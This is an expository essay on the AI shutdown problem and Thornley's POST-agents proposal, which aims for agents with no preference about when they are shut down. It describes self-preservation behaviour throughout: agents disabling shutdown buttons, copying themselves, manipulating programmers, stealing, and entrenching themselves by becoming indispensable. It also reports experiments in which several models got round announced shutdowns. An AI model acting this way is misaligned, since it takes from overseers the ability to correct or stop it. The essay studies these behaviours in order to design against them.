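# Agents with no preference about when they are shut down, and whether they still make themselves indispensable

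## The shutdown problem and the idea of an agent with no preference about when it ends

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that people can switch off when they want to, and that does useful work until then. An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that pursues goals by acting: it browses the web, runs code, sends messages or moves a robot arm. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, originally framed the problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, divides it into three requirements:

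- the agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
- it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- it otherwise pursues goals competently.

The third condition rules out a machine that does nothing, which would meet the first two. Thornley adds that if researchers can only build shutdownable agents that are useless, some developer may build one that is useful but not shutdownable. The ban on causing the button to be pressed also matters because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that prefers to have its button pressed might do harm on purpose until somebody presses it.

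Simple systems don't raise the shutdown problem. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has no information about an off switch and no way to reach one, so whether it stops depends only on the people running it. An agent that understands its own situation would often have a reason to avoid shutdown, because most goals go better if the agent is still around to pursue them. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". Such an agent could disable the switch, copy itself to another server, or make promises and threats.

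Soares and colleagues wanted a broader property, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent also lets people change its goals, repairs or reports broken safety equipment, and builds only successors that accept correction. Thornley's work and most of what follows concern only shutdown.

### Why most agents care when they stop

Soares and colleagues studied an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a numerical score and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. They proposed giving the agent one set of scores to use if nobody presses the shutdown button and another, which rewards shutdown, to use if somebody does. It is hard to decide how large the shutdown score should be.

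An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose carrying on is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth *c*, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent can also spend some effort persuading its programmers not to press the button, which cuts the chance of a press to one in ten but lowers the value of carrying on to 9. Leaving the programmers alone has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*. Persuading them has an expected score of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, which is higher whenever *c* is below 7.75. If the agent instead spends the same effort provoking them, raising the chance of a press to nine in ten, it does better than leaving them alone whenever *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will give up some value to prevent the press if the shutdown score is too low, and to cause the press if it is too high.

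The example has a safe band between 7.75 and 10.25 only because the agent must give up some value to manipulate. As that amount falls towards zero, the band narrows to the single point 10, where stopping and carrying on are worth exactly the same.

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents and are stated in terms of trajectories and lotteries. A *trajectory* is one possible sequence of the agent's states and actions over its whole life, up to shutdown. Its length is the number of timesteps before the agent receives the shutdown signal, and never receiving it counts as one more length. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories. An agent that is unsure how its actions will turn out is choosing between lotteries when it chooses how to act.

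Thornley's later work defines *preference* purely by behaviour, and the rest of the argument depends on this definition. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X when offered a choice between them. It lacks a preference if it chooses at random, whatever the odds. The agent doesn't need to feel or want anything. Other writers use a different definition, on which an agent without a preference sticks with what it already has. Thornley avoids that definition partly because many choices have no obvious status quo.

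An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. The first is indifference, which ends when either option gets slightly better. Someone offered two envelopes with three dollar bills in each doesn't care which to take, but would prefer either one if it held an extra bill. The second is a preferential gap, which survives small changes. A person torn between a career as an accountant and one as a clown will probably stay torn if the accountant's salary goes up by a dollar. An agent has *complete* preferences if it has no preferential gaps, so whenever it lacks a preference, it is indifferent.

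The problem starts with completeness, even though it looks like a harmless assumption. The simplest proof is in *The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post that Thornley published in the same year as the journal article and under almost the same title. An agent whose job is to make money must prefer a long life in which it makes $2 to a long life in which it makes $1. If it is indifferent between some shorter life and the $1 life, it prefers the $2 life to the shorter one. If it is indifferent between the shorter life and the $2 life, it prefers the shorter life to the $1 life. It can therefore be indifferent between the shorter life and at most one of the long lives, so completeness requires it to have a preference about when it stops in the other case.

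In the journal article's larger example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer within the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In each of the other thirty or more, it prefers either early or late shutdown. The more finely an agent distinguishes between good and bad work, the rarer these ties are.

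Two companion theorems connect an agent's preferences to its behavior. In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, in which case humans press it with probability *g*, or act to lower that probability to *f* or raise it to *h*. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome will reliably lower the probability, and one that prefers the pressed outcome will reliably raise it. The last theorem shows that an agent with any patience at all will in some cases sacrifice some of its goal now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

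Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these results should cause much alarm, because they describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that something is going wrong, so an agent that puts any weight on avoiding disaster, or on what people want, may well prefer to stop once it receives one. He compares it to a dog that would like to eat what it found on a walk but drops it when told. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the most thorough study he discusses, by Schlatter and colleagues, three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. With a plain instruction to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

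Thorstad seems right that the theorems imply a catastrophe only with extra assumptions about what the agent believes and how little it cares about human wishes. His point matters for estimating how often a safeguard will be needed, but not for judging whether a given safeguard works. Thornley's proposed safeguard is meant for exactly the case in which the agent turns out not to care about those wishes.

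### Preferences only between lives of the same length

If completeness causes the trouble, one remedy is to build agents without it. This can sound incoherent, so Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts with an ice cream example. A customer picks at random between pistachio and mint. The next day the shop has chocolate chips, and the customer picks at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. On the third day the pistachio has run out, and the customer takes mint with chips over plain mint without hesitating. People often behave this way, but no assignment of a single number to each flavour reproduces the pattern, because pistachio would have to equal both mints even though the customer values mint with chips more than plain mint.

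Thornley's design asks for an extreme form of the same thing. The customer's gap has limits, since raisins in the mint would send him straight to the pistachio. The agent's gap has none. The condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, and it has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

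Thornley illustrates the idea with two agents. The first is misaligned and cares only about paperclips, and Thornley uses it to test whether a POST-agent stays shutdownable when its goals are bad. Between two lives of equal length, it always takes the one with more paperclips. Between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with a million, it chooses at random, and it would do the same if the short life had the million and the long life had one. The second agent is aligned, and Thornley uses it to test whether a POST-agent can be useful when its goals are good. Between lives of equal length, it prefers the one that leaves more money in its user's bank account.

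Almost any action a real agent could take leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent usually chooses between lotteries rather than between outcomes with known shutdown times. Thornley derives a rule for these choices, called Neutrality, from POST and some further conditions. An agent that follows Neutrality never accepts doing worse by its own goals, given shutdown at a particular time, in order to shift probability from one shutdown time to another.

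Thornley first called his idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and now calls it the POST-Agents Proposal. He came to think the old name was terrible, partly because people misunderstand incomplete preferences and partly because of the jokes. He offers the proposal as a third line of defence. The first is full alignment, an agent that always does what people want. The second is an agent trained to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both may fail for the same reasons: trainers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can yet check which lesson it learned, and it may begin to work against its trainers partway through training.

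Thornley thinks POST is easier to instil than full alignment or an aversion to resisting shutdown because it is simpler. Full alignment depends on complex human preferences, and so does the aversion, since people have to decide what counts as resisting. For example, he counts an agent as resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user. POST requires no such judgement. The agent only has to compare the lengths of its possible lives and choose at random between those of different lengths. The training method encourages this by lowering the reward each time the agent repeats a length.

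One reader of the forum post doubted that POST is natural for an AI system to learn, and thought it would have to generalize from toy environments to circumstances nothing like them. Thornley answered that any capable agent will keep track of how long it stays operational, so POST uses a feature the agent already represents. He added that trainers can tell when a choice violates POST, whereas someone training for honesty can't grade answers to questions nobody knows how to answer. His reply gives more reason to think POST is simple to learn than to think the training will generalize, which experiments would have to test.

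There is also an old worry that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose the ice cream customer starts with mint and chips. He has no preference against swapping it for pistachio, or against then swapping the pistachio for plain mint. If he makes both swaps, he will pay to get the chips back, and he ends with what he had at the start, less the fee. A capable agent might notice this danger and fill in its missing preferences to protect itself, and it would then no longer satisfy POST. Thornley answers that the agent can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Having given up mint with chips, it refuses plain mint. Some philosophers think it irrational to let the past govern a choice like this, but Thornley says that for an engineer it is enough that an agent can do it. He concedes in a footnote to *The Shutdown Problem* that filling in the preferences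 would also protect the agent, so somebody has to make sure it sticks to a plan instead.

### Entrenchment

Soares and colleagues list several ways an agent could defeat its shutdown button. It could disable the shutdown code, physically prevent anyone from reaching the button, build other agents that have no button, or manipulate the programmers into not pressing it. Manipulation differs from the other methods because it leaves the programmers able to press the button but removes their desire to.

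*Entrenchment* is any change, intended or not, that makes people less able or less willing to shut an agent down, including their growing dependence on it. An agent is *indispensable* to the extent that the people who could shut it down would lose something they need by doing so. An agent can become indispensable without deceiving anyone, since people may decide for good reasons not to shut it down, correctly understanding what they would lose.

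Writers on AI risk have described this kind of dependence without referring to POST. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to power grids, which a society can switch off only at immense cost, and argues that each gain in efficiency from AI makes it harder to do without. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes controllers who recognise that they ought to take a system offline but are unwilling to. The reason may be revenue, a service that would fail without the system, powerful investors, or managers who have staked their reputations on the project and have trouble admitting that it went wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to the switch and still lose effective control because it has no workable alternative.

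None of these accounts needs an agent that is trying to survive. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and considers an AI whose top objective is to shut itself down. In one of the paper's worrying scenarios, the AI's safeguards hold and it never manages to shut itself down. In the meantime it helps people with many things, and they become extremely dependent on it, perhaps for their existence.

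In Thornley's model, cutting the shutdown button's wire and persuading someone not to press it are equivalent, because each lowers the probability of a press from *g* to some smaller *f*. POST-agents have no preference for the smaller probability, and under Neutrality they will not give anything up to get it. But an agent can sometimes entrench itself without giving anything up. One reader of the forum post imagined a model, superhumanly good at persuasion, that could finish a sentence in two ways. Both made the same progress on its task, but one left the user more reluctant to press the button. An agent might also do its work so well that its users let every alternative lapse. The remaining question is what the agent does when staying on requires no sacrifice, or when the act that makes it hard to remove is also the best way to pursue its goals.

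## Why these agents do not pay to delay shutdown

Suppose a language model has to draft a speech for a mayor, and the draft will get a score from 0 to 10. The model has a 60 per cent chance of shutting down early, after 60,000 timesteps, when it can deliver a draft scoring 4. Otherwise it will shut down after 110,000 timesteps and can deliver a draft scoring 9. The model could also spend some of its time starting a process that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 30 per cent. That would leave less time for the speech, which would score 3 after an early shutdown and 8 after a late one.

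In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained language models and some simpler agents to satisfy POST. The revised version adds test prompts like the example, which check whether the trained models will pay to influence their own shutdown.

A model that maximises its expected score will interfere by starting the process. Leaving the process alone has an expected score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0, and starting it has an expected score of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5. Interfering makes the draft a point worse whenever shutdown comes, and the expected score is higher only because interfering also raises the chance of a later shutdown, when the draft scores more, from 0.4 to 0.7. That raises the expected score by 1.5 points, while the lost work lowers it by 1.

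The *conditional payoff* of an action is how well it does by the agent's own goals, given that shutdown comes at a particular time. Leaving the process alone has a conditional payoff of 4 for a short life and 9 for a long one, while interfering has payoffs of 3 and 8. A POST-agent has no preference between the short life that scores 4 and the long life that scores 9, so it should see no value in delaying shutdown and should still prefer not to lose a point. But POST alone doesn't prove this, because it covers only lives of known length, and the model here is choosing between lotteries. Thornley extends the argument from lives to lotteries in several steps, each with its own assumptions.

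### From lives to lotteries

Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give some chance to exactly the same trajectory-lengths, even if the chances differ. For example, a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of length 1 and a 40 per cent chance of length 2 is same-length with one that gives those lengths chances of 90 and 10 per cent. Two lotteries are *different-length* if they have no possible length in common, and *part-shared-length* if they have some in common but not all. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL) extends POST. An agent that satisfies POSL has no preference between any two lotteries that are different-length or part-shared-length.

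Trainers could aim for POSL directly, using the same method as for POST, but Thornley also derives it from POST. For different-length lotteries, the derivation assumes Negative Dominance, which says that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. If the two lotteries have no length in common, POST rules out every such preference between outcomes, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

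Part-shared-length lotteries are harder. Suppose one option is certain to give a short life that earns $3. Another gives a short life that earns $2 with probability two-thirds, and a long life that earns $5 with probability one-third. By a money-making POST-agent's own preferences, the certain $3 is probably better and never worse. But if the agent always preferred options for that reason, its preferences would form a cycle. Six options show this, given three equally likely states of the world.

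| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In two of the three states, each option gives a better life than the option below it, and the two lives are the same length. In the remaining state, the two lives differ in length, so the agent has no preference between them. By the reasoning above, the agent would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down to F. But it would also prefer F to A for the same reason, so its preferences would form a cycle.

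Thornley adds two conditions. Acyclicity requires that preferences never run in a circle. Non-Arbitrariness requires that an agent with any preferences between part-shared-length lotteries has them in the clearest cases, where one option is very probably better and never worse. Preferences in those cases would run in a circle, so the agent has no preferences between part-shared-length lotteries. The argument from the table works if a two-thirds chance counts as "very probably", and a table with more states covers stricter standards.

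Non-Arbitrariness looks like the most doubtful of these conditions, because a trained neural network could easily end up with a few preferences that fit no pattern. But the proof that the agent won't pay to delay shutdown doesn't depend on it. That proof compares only the parts of a lottery that each have a single length, so the simpler argument from Negative Dominance is enough.

### Why the agent does not toss a coin over its own shutdown

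POST-agents choose at random between lives of different lengths. A POST-agent would therefore choose at random between letting people shut it down and stopping them if it saw this as a choice between a life that was sure to be short and one that was sure to be long.

Thornley answers that a competent agent never sees a choice that way, because resistance can fail and people who are free to press the button may change their minds. Allowing shutdown might mean a 99 per cent chance of stopping at the first timestep and a 1 per cent chance of stopping at the second, and resisting might reverse these figures. The two lotteries are same-length despite the lopsided odds, so POSL allows the agent to prefer one to the other.

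An agent that assigned zero probability to shutdown at some time would have a serious defect. If it revised its beliefs by conditioning on evidence, it could never raise that probability. It might also accept a bet in which it lost everything if shutdown came at that time and won nothing otherwise. Real networks only approximate an agent without this defect, and one may well treat a tiny probability as zero. In that case the argument does not apply, and a POST-agent might choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

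The argument that the agent always chooses between same-length lotteries is about its beliefs and does not settle what it prefers. An ordinary agent that prefers long lives also always chooses between such lotteries, and that preference makes it resist shutdown. Training for POST removes the preference by offering choices between lives of known and different lengths. The agent will not face such choices after deployment, but its lack of preference between those lives affects how it chooses under uncertainty.

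### The bribed ice cream seller

The next assumption is If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, which Thornley shortens to ILPACS. He explains it with another example from the ice cream shop. The shop is giving away ice cream, and a spin of a wheel decides which of five flavours the customer gets. The customer has no preference among the five. The seller offers to bias the wheel towards any flavour the customer chooses for a dollar, though he can't rule the others out.

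A customer with no preference between the flavours keeps his dollar. He would also refuse if he had to pay only when a particular flavour came up, or if he had to accept a blander version of one flavour instead of paying. This is true whether his lack of preference is indifference or a preferential gap.

In its exact version, ILPACS is the condition that an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y whenever it has no preference among the parts of X, prefers at least one of them to the matching part of Y, and, for every other matching pair, either prefers X's part or is indifferent. The preference for X must hold whatever the probabilities of the parts, so long as each is strictly between zero and one.

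Thornley gives two reasons to expect this of competent agents. The first is that breaking the rule looks incoherent. For example, customers might be able to name a flavour or spin the wheel on Mondays, but have to spin on Tuesdays, when they can bribe the seller. A customer who breaks the rule is happy to spin on Monday but pays the bribe on Tuesday. He had no reason to spin on Monday if he likes some flavours better, and he has no reason to pay on Tuesday if he doesn't.

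The other reason comes from training. A coffee-fetching robot may choose at random between two identical cups, and its trainers have no reason to correct that. But if a barista hands out the cups at random and the robot tips him to favour the right-hand one, the robot wastes its user's money, and its trainers will correct that. Thornley thinks the point generalises, because if a trained agent chooses at random between two things, its user probably doesn't mind which it chooses.

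This second reason applies less well to shutdown, because the mayor's office cares whether it gets the speech that scores 4 or the one that scores 9. If trainers put the model in settings where it could delay its own shutdown, and rewarded it only for the finished speech's score, they would on average be rewarding it for paying the bribe. To avoid this, they would have to keep such settings out of ordinary training or penalise the payment directly. The agent might still learn from coffee cups and similar cases not to pay to shift probability between things it doesn't rank, and apply that to its own lifespan, but only experiments can show whether it would generalise this way.

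### The proof of Neutrality

POSL and ILPACS together imply *Neutrality*. Take two same-length lotteries, X and Y. Suppose that for at least one possible shutdown time the agent prefers X to Y, given shutdown at that time, and that for every other possible time it either prefers X or is indifferent. Neutrality is the condition that the agent then reliably chooses X. In the speechwriting case, the proof goes as follows:

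1. Split each lottery by length. Leaving the process alone consists of an early part that scores 4 and a late part that scores 9. Interfering consists of an early part that scores 3 and a late part that scores 8.
2. The early and late parts of leaving it alone are different-length lotteries, so by POSL the agent has no preference between them.
3. Within each length the agent prefers the higher score, so it prefers 4 to 3 and 9 to 8.
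4. By ILPACS, it prefers leaving the process alone, and so it reliably does.

The proof works for any number of possible lengths and any chances of early and late shutdown, as long as every chance is above zero. In unpublished work, the philosopher Sami Petersen derives Neutrality from a different principle. It sorts lives into classes whose members the agent can rank against each other, then compares two lotteries class by class. Anyone who doubts ILPACS can reach Neutrality this way instead, though Petersen's principle relies on much the same idea, that an option at least as good in every class and better in one is better overall.

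Reasoning of this kind can go badly wrong. In a case from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect her parked car. Whether she comes back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, she will wish she had kept the $10. But it doesn't follow that she should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that the driver would rather lose $10 and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. A POST-agent has no such preference for the longer life. The reply is sound, but only to the extent that the agent satisfies POST. An agent that kept even a slight preference for long lives would be in something like the driver's position, and might accept a small enough loss to delay shutdown.

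The word *neutrality* also refers to a score used in experiments on these agents. The score tests for POST by measuring how evenly an agent divides its choices when it can pick its own lifespan. Thorstad explains that the policies that score highest are equally likely to bring about each possible length. Neutrality in the sense of the proof gives the agent no reason to even out its chances, and the speechwriting model would not give up a point to change 60 and 40 per cent to 50 and 50.

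### When resisting is costly

Neutrality covers choices between two lotteries, but a real agent has many options at once. *Maximality* extends Neutrality to choices among more than two options. An agent that satisfies Maximality never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the remaining options.

The last condition, *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* (ReSIC), concerns the situation as well as the agent. It is true in a situation if, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a same-length way of allowing it whose conditional payoffs are at least as good at every length and better at some length. By Neutrality, the agent prefers that alternative to resisting, and by Maximality it never resists while the alternative is available. An agent that satisfies both therefore never resists shutdown where ReSIC is true, whatever other options it has. If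 a parallel condition holds for seeking shutdown, so that every way of causing the button to be pressed is worse in this sense than some way of not causing it, the agent won't cause the button to be pressed either.

Thornley thinks ReSIC is true in almost every situation. Resistance takes time, energy or computing power, and the agent could nearly always have used these to pursue its goals instead. The loss can be tiny. If interfering lowered the speechwriting model's score by only a hundredth of a point at each length, a neutral agent would still decline to interfere, even though doing so would raise its expected score from 6.0 to 7.49.

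ReSIC is an empirical claim, though, and no theorem guarantees it. It can fail when the same act both serves the agent's goals and blocks shutdown. For example, a paperclip-making agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. ReSIC can also fail when surviving would be evidence that the agent's prospects are good. And it fails if the agent prefers resisting shutdown for its own sake, which Thornley names as the one kind of preference between lives of equal length that trainers have to keep the agent from acquiring.

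Neutral agents may still give up some work to avoid other kinds of harm. A robot wrecked by a car may receive the shutdown signal no sooner than a working one, so its trajectory may be just as long. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot is certain to receive the signal at the fifth timestep. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of doing four units of work or none, which averages two. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it is certain to do three. Both options are the same length, so the robot compares them by expected work and waits. Neutrality covers only shutdowns that match the definition used in training, so the robot would treat an operator cutting the power without sending the signal as a hazard like the car.

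### Timestep Dominance, the earlier version

In his 2024 forum post, Thornley used a condition called Timestep Dominance. He assumed that the agent gains some utility at each timestep and that its total utility is the sum up to shutdown. One lottery timestep-dominates another if its expected total utility is at least as high given shutdown at every timestep, and higher given shutdown at at least one. An agent satisfies the Timestep Dominance Principle if it always prefers a lottery to any other that the lottery timestep-dominates.

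In the post's main example, which has the same structure as the mayor's speech, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. Leaving it alone gives a total utility of 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. Blocking it lowers those totals to 0 and 2 but makes late shutdown far more likely, so the expected total rises from 1.2 to 1.8. An agent that maximises the expected total therefore blocks the button, but one that follows Timestep Dominance leaves it alone, because that is better by one unit whether shutdown comes early or late.

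Thornley now treats Timestep Dominance as an earlier name for a condition similar to Neutrality, but the two differ. Timestep Dominance adds up utility over time, while Neutrality refers only to what the agent prefers given a certain length, so Neutrality also covers an agent whose goal doesn't divide into timesteps, such as one that cares only about the quality of a finished speech. Timestep Dominance was also a separate training target. Thornley suggested lowering an agent's reward whenever it chose a dominated lottery, and expected POST to make Timestep Dominance easier to learn. Neutrality instead follows from POSL and ILPACS. The 2024 argument also relied on the hypothesis that some way of not resisting timestep-dominates every act of resistance in all cases. The later paper claims this for almost all situations and discusses the exceptions.

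In many choices, each option is better at some length, and neither condition settles those choices. In 2024, Thornley and Petersen suggested that the agent maximise its expected total among the lotteries that no other option timestep-dominates. This would have made its choices depend on the probabilities again. If starting the process left the speech's scores at 4 and 9, neither option would dominate, and the suggested rule would make the model interfere every time, because interfering would raise its expected score from 6.0 to 7.5. The later rule, Neutrality+, settles such choices without using those probabilities.

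### Neutrality+ and long-term investment

Thornley uses a case he calls Exploit or Invest to test whether an agent that ignored the odds of early shutdown would take whatever it could get immediately. The agent cares about its user's bank balance. It can choose Exploit, which adds $1 now and nothing later, or Invest, which adds nothing now and $3 at the next timestep if the agent is still running. Whichever it chooses, there is a 1 per cent chance that it will be shut down before then.

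Exploit earns $1 whenever shutdown comes. Invest earns nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late. Exploit is better in a short life and Invest is better in a long one, so Neutrality doesn't apply. The agent needs a way to weigh losing $1 in a short life against gaining $2 in a long one, even though it has no preference between short and long lives.

Thornley starts by giving the agent a separate utility function for each length of life. He assumes that its preferences between lotteries over lives of the same length satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. POST allows this because it rules out only preferences between lives of different lengths. The functions do not yet share a scale, so the utility of a dollar in a short life cannot be compared with that of a dollar in a long one.

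The agent's choices between lotteries set the scale for comparing payoffs in short and long lives. Suppose two lotteries each give an even chance of a short life and a long one. One adds a dollar if the life is short, and the other adds a dollar if it is long. If the agent is indifferent between them, the dollar counts equally at both lengths. Thornley calls this method the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and trainers can use it to control the scale. They make the agent indifferent by training it to choose at random between the two lotteries and to switch reliably to whichever one they improve, for example by raising the dollar in the short life to two.

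The rest of the derivation links Invest to Exploit through a chain of comparisons. Suppose a dollar is worth the same in a short life as in a long one. The chain uses two more lotteries, each with an equal chance of a short life or a long one. The first pays nothing in the short life and $2.50 in the long one. The second pays $1.20 in the short life and $1.30 in the long one.

- By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest, with its payoffs of $0 and $3, to the lottery that pays $0 and $2.50.
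- By the Ramsey Yardstick, it is indifferent between the lottery that pays $0 and $2.50 and the one that pays $1.20 and $1.30, because the change adds $1.20 at one length and removes $1.20 at the other.
- By Neutrality, it prefers the lottery that pays $1.20 and $1.30 to Exploit, which pays $1 at both lengths.
- If its preferences are transitive, it therefore prefers Invest to Exploit.

The real chances of shutdown, 1 and 99 per cent, don't affect the result whenever the proof uses Neutrality to compare an actual option with an invented lottery. With more than two possible lengths, the proof also needs an assumption called Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. Under this assumption, an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries with the same chances of each length stays indifferent when each becomes part of a larger, otherwise identical lottery.

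The result is *Neutrality+*. For any two lotteries X and Y with the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent reliably chooses X if

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ) > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + … + uₙ(Yₙ),

where X₁ is what X offers given the first possible length, u₁ is the agent's utility function for lives of that length, and so on. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option in question. An agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out.

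The agent can still give some lengths of life more weight than others. If *w* and *v* are the weights of a dollar in a short life and in a long one, Exploit is worth *w* + *v* and Invest is worth 3*v*, so the agent invests if *w* is less than twice *v*. The weights are the same for every option, and the agent can't change them by acting. To make it treat short lives as half as likely as long ones, the trainers make an extra dollar in a short life count as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one. Cullen and colleagues describe the agent as maximising expected utility while treating the probabilities of the different lengths as fixed, though not necessarily equal.

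Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at any given moment. Such a person would still save for the future if that chance was small, but would see no point in trying to live longer. The agent behaves like this person but can know that it could delay its shutdown, so the design does not depend on giving it a false belief that it might later correct.

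The drawback of fixed weights is that they don't change with the odds of shutdown. If the chance of early shutdown in Exploit or Invest were 99 per cent, Invest would earn 3 cents on average and Exploit a dollar, but an agent with equal weights would still invest. Trainers would have to choose weights that suited the agent's working conditions, and the agent would make poor investments if those conditions changed.

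### Costly, free and beneficial interference

In the mayor's speech example, interfering lowers the score by one point at each length. Two variants keep the same shift in probability but change the scores. In the first, the process takes no time away from the speech, which still scores 4 or 9. In the second, the process also helps with the writing, and the speech scores 5 or 10. The last column adds the two scores, as Neutrality+ does when both lengths have equal weight.

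| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 13 |
| Costly interference | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Free interference | 30% | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 13 |
| Beneficial interference | 30% | 5 | 10 | 8.5 | 15 |

A model that maximises its expected score interferes in all three cases. Given a choice between interfering and leaving things alone, an agent that satisfies Neutrality behaves differently in each case.

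Neutrality rules out interference that lowers the agent's score at both lengths. It doesn't apply when interference leaves both scores unchanged, because it requires one option to be better at some length. Neutrality+ neither forbids nor requires such interference, because the sums are equal, and the proofs don't rule out the agent sometimes interfering by chance. When interference raises the score at both lengths, Neutrality requires it, so the agent starts the process every time, which halves its chance of an early shutdown.

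When the interference is a form of entrenchment, the second case is *free entrenchment* and the third is *by-product entrenchment*. The agent in the third case acts to get the better speech, and would do the same even if the process doubled its chance of an early shutdown.

Thornley accepts an example of this in which an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can work for $1 or steal $2. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 whether it worked or stole. Working therefore yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3. But stealing yields a dollar more than working whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals.

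The forum post argues that any shutdownable agent has to be reckless in this way. Suppose Thornley's agent could earn $1 while disabling its shutdown button, or $2 while leaving the button alone and almost certainly shutting down. The money and probabilities are the same as in the choice between working and stealing, so an agent that cares only about money can't turn down the theft without also disabling the button. Thornley's remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing, so that theft is the worse option whether it shuts down early or late. The agent will let people do this as long as resisting uses up resources.

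Neutrality depends only on whether interfering raises or lowers the payoffs, not on by how much. If the process lowered the score at one length by a hundredth of a point and left the other unchanged, a neutral agent would never start it. If it raised the score at one length by a hundredth of a point and did not lower the other, the agent would always start it, however large the effect on its chance of shutdown. When interfering raises the score at one length and lowers it at the other, the agent decides using Neutrality+. Changing the scores to 3.5 and 10 would raise their sum from 13 to 13.5, so an agent with equal weights would start the process. An agent that gave early shutdown three times the weight of late shutdown would not, because its weighted total would fall from 21 to 20.5.

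Whether the same interference is beneficial or costly also depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose the model could improve the speech to 5 or 10 without affecting its shutdown, perhaps by asking a colleague for comments. Interfering would then be neither beneficial nor costly. If the comments brought the speech to 5.5 or 10, interfering would be costly and the model would never do it. ReSIC can therefore hold even when an act that delays shutdown helps the agent's work. It requires only a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for the work at every length, and better at one.

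## What the agent does when entrenchment is free

The reader who imagined the persuasive model, with its two equally useful ways to finish a sentence, raised the problem in a comment on Thornley's forum post of 23 February 2024. The reader asked whether many such chances wouldn't lead the model to manipulate its users into keeping it on, even if it never made any extra effort to do so.

Thornley replied that people can probably arrange things so that the agent always has to give up at least a little of something it values to prevent shutdown. He conceded that this may not always be possible, but added that when a POST-agent would give up nothing, it has no preference between preventing shutdown and leaving it alone. It chooses at random, so an agent with many such opportunities "won't reliably choose to delay shutdown rather than hasten it".

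In footnote 21 and section 21.4 of the post, Thornley defines resisting shutdown as *trying* to prevent the button from being pressed. This excludes an agent that prevents it as a side effect of doing something else. His example, like the paperclip factory, is an agent that happens to build a lemonade stand on top of the button. He is optimistic about such cases because misaligned agents are hard to control largely when they are working against people, and this one isn't. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was less sure. He commented that tricking people or hiding things from them will often delay shutdown as a side effect, and that "incidental" is a poor word for it.

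In the lemonade stand example, the agent builds on the button because that is the best site, and it would lose sales by moving. The reader's problem is different because the persuasive model would lose nothing by choosing the other sentence. Neither passage covers a choice like that, so where people can't make entrenchment worse for the agent, Thornley's answer depends entirely on the random choice.

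### Random choice need not be even

Thornley's definition of a lack of preference doesn't specify how often the agent must choose each option. A model that picks the entrenching sentence nine times out of ten still lacks a preference between the two sentences. The proof of Neutrality works whatever the odds are, so they make no difference when delaying shutdown would set back the agent's goals. When delay wouldn't set them back, the goals no longer decide the choice, so the odds matter.

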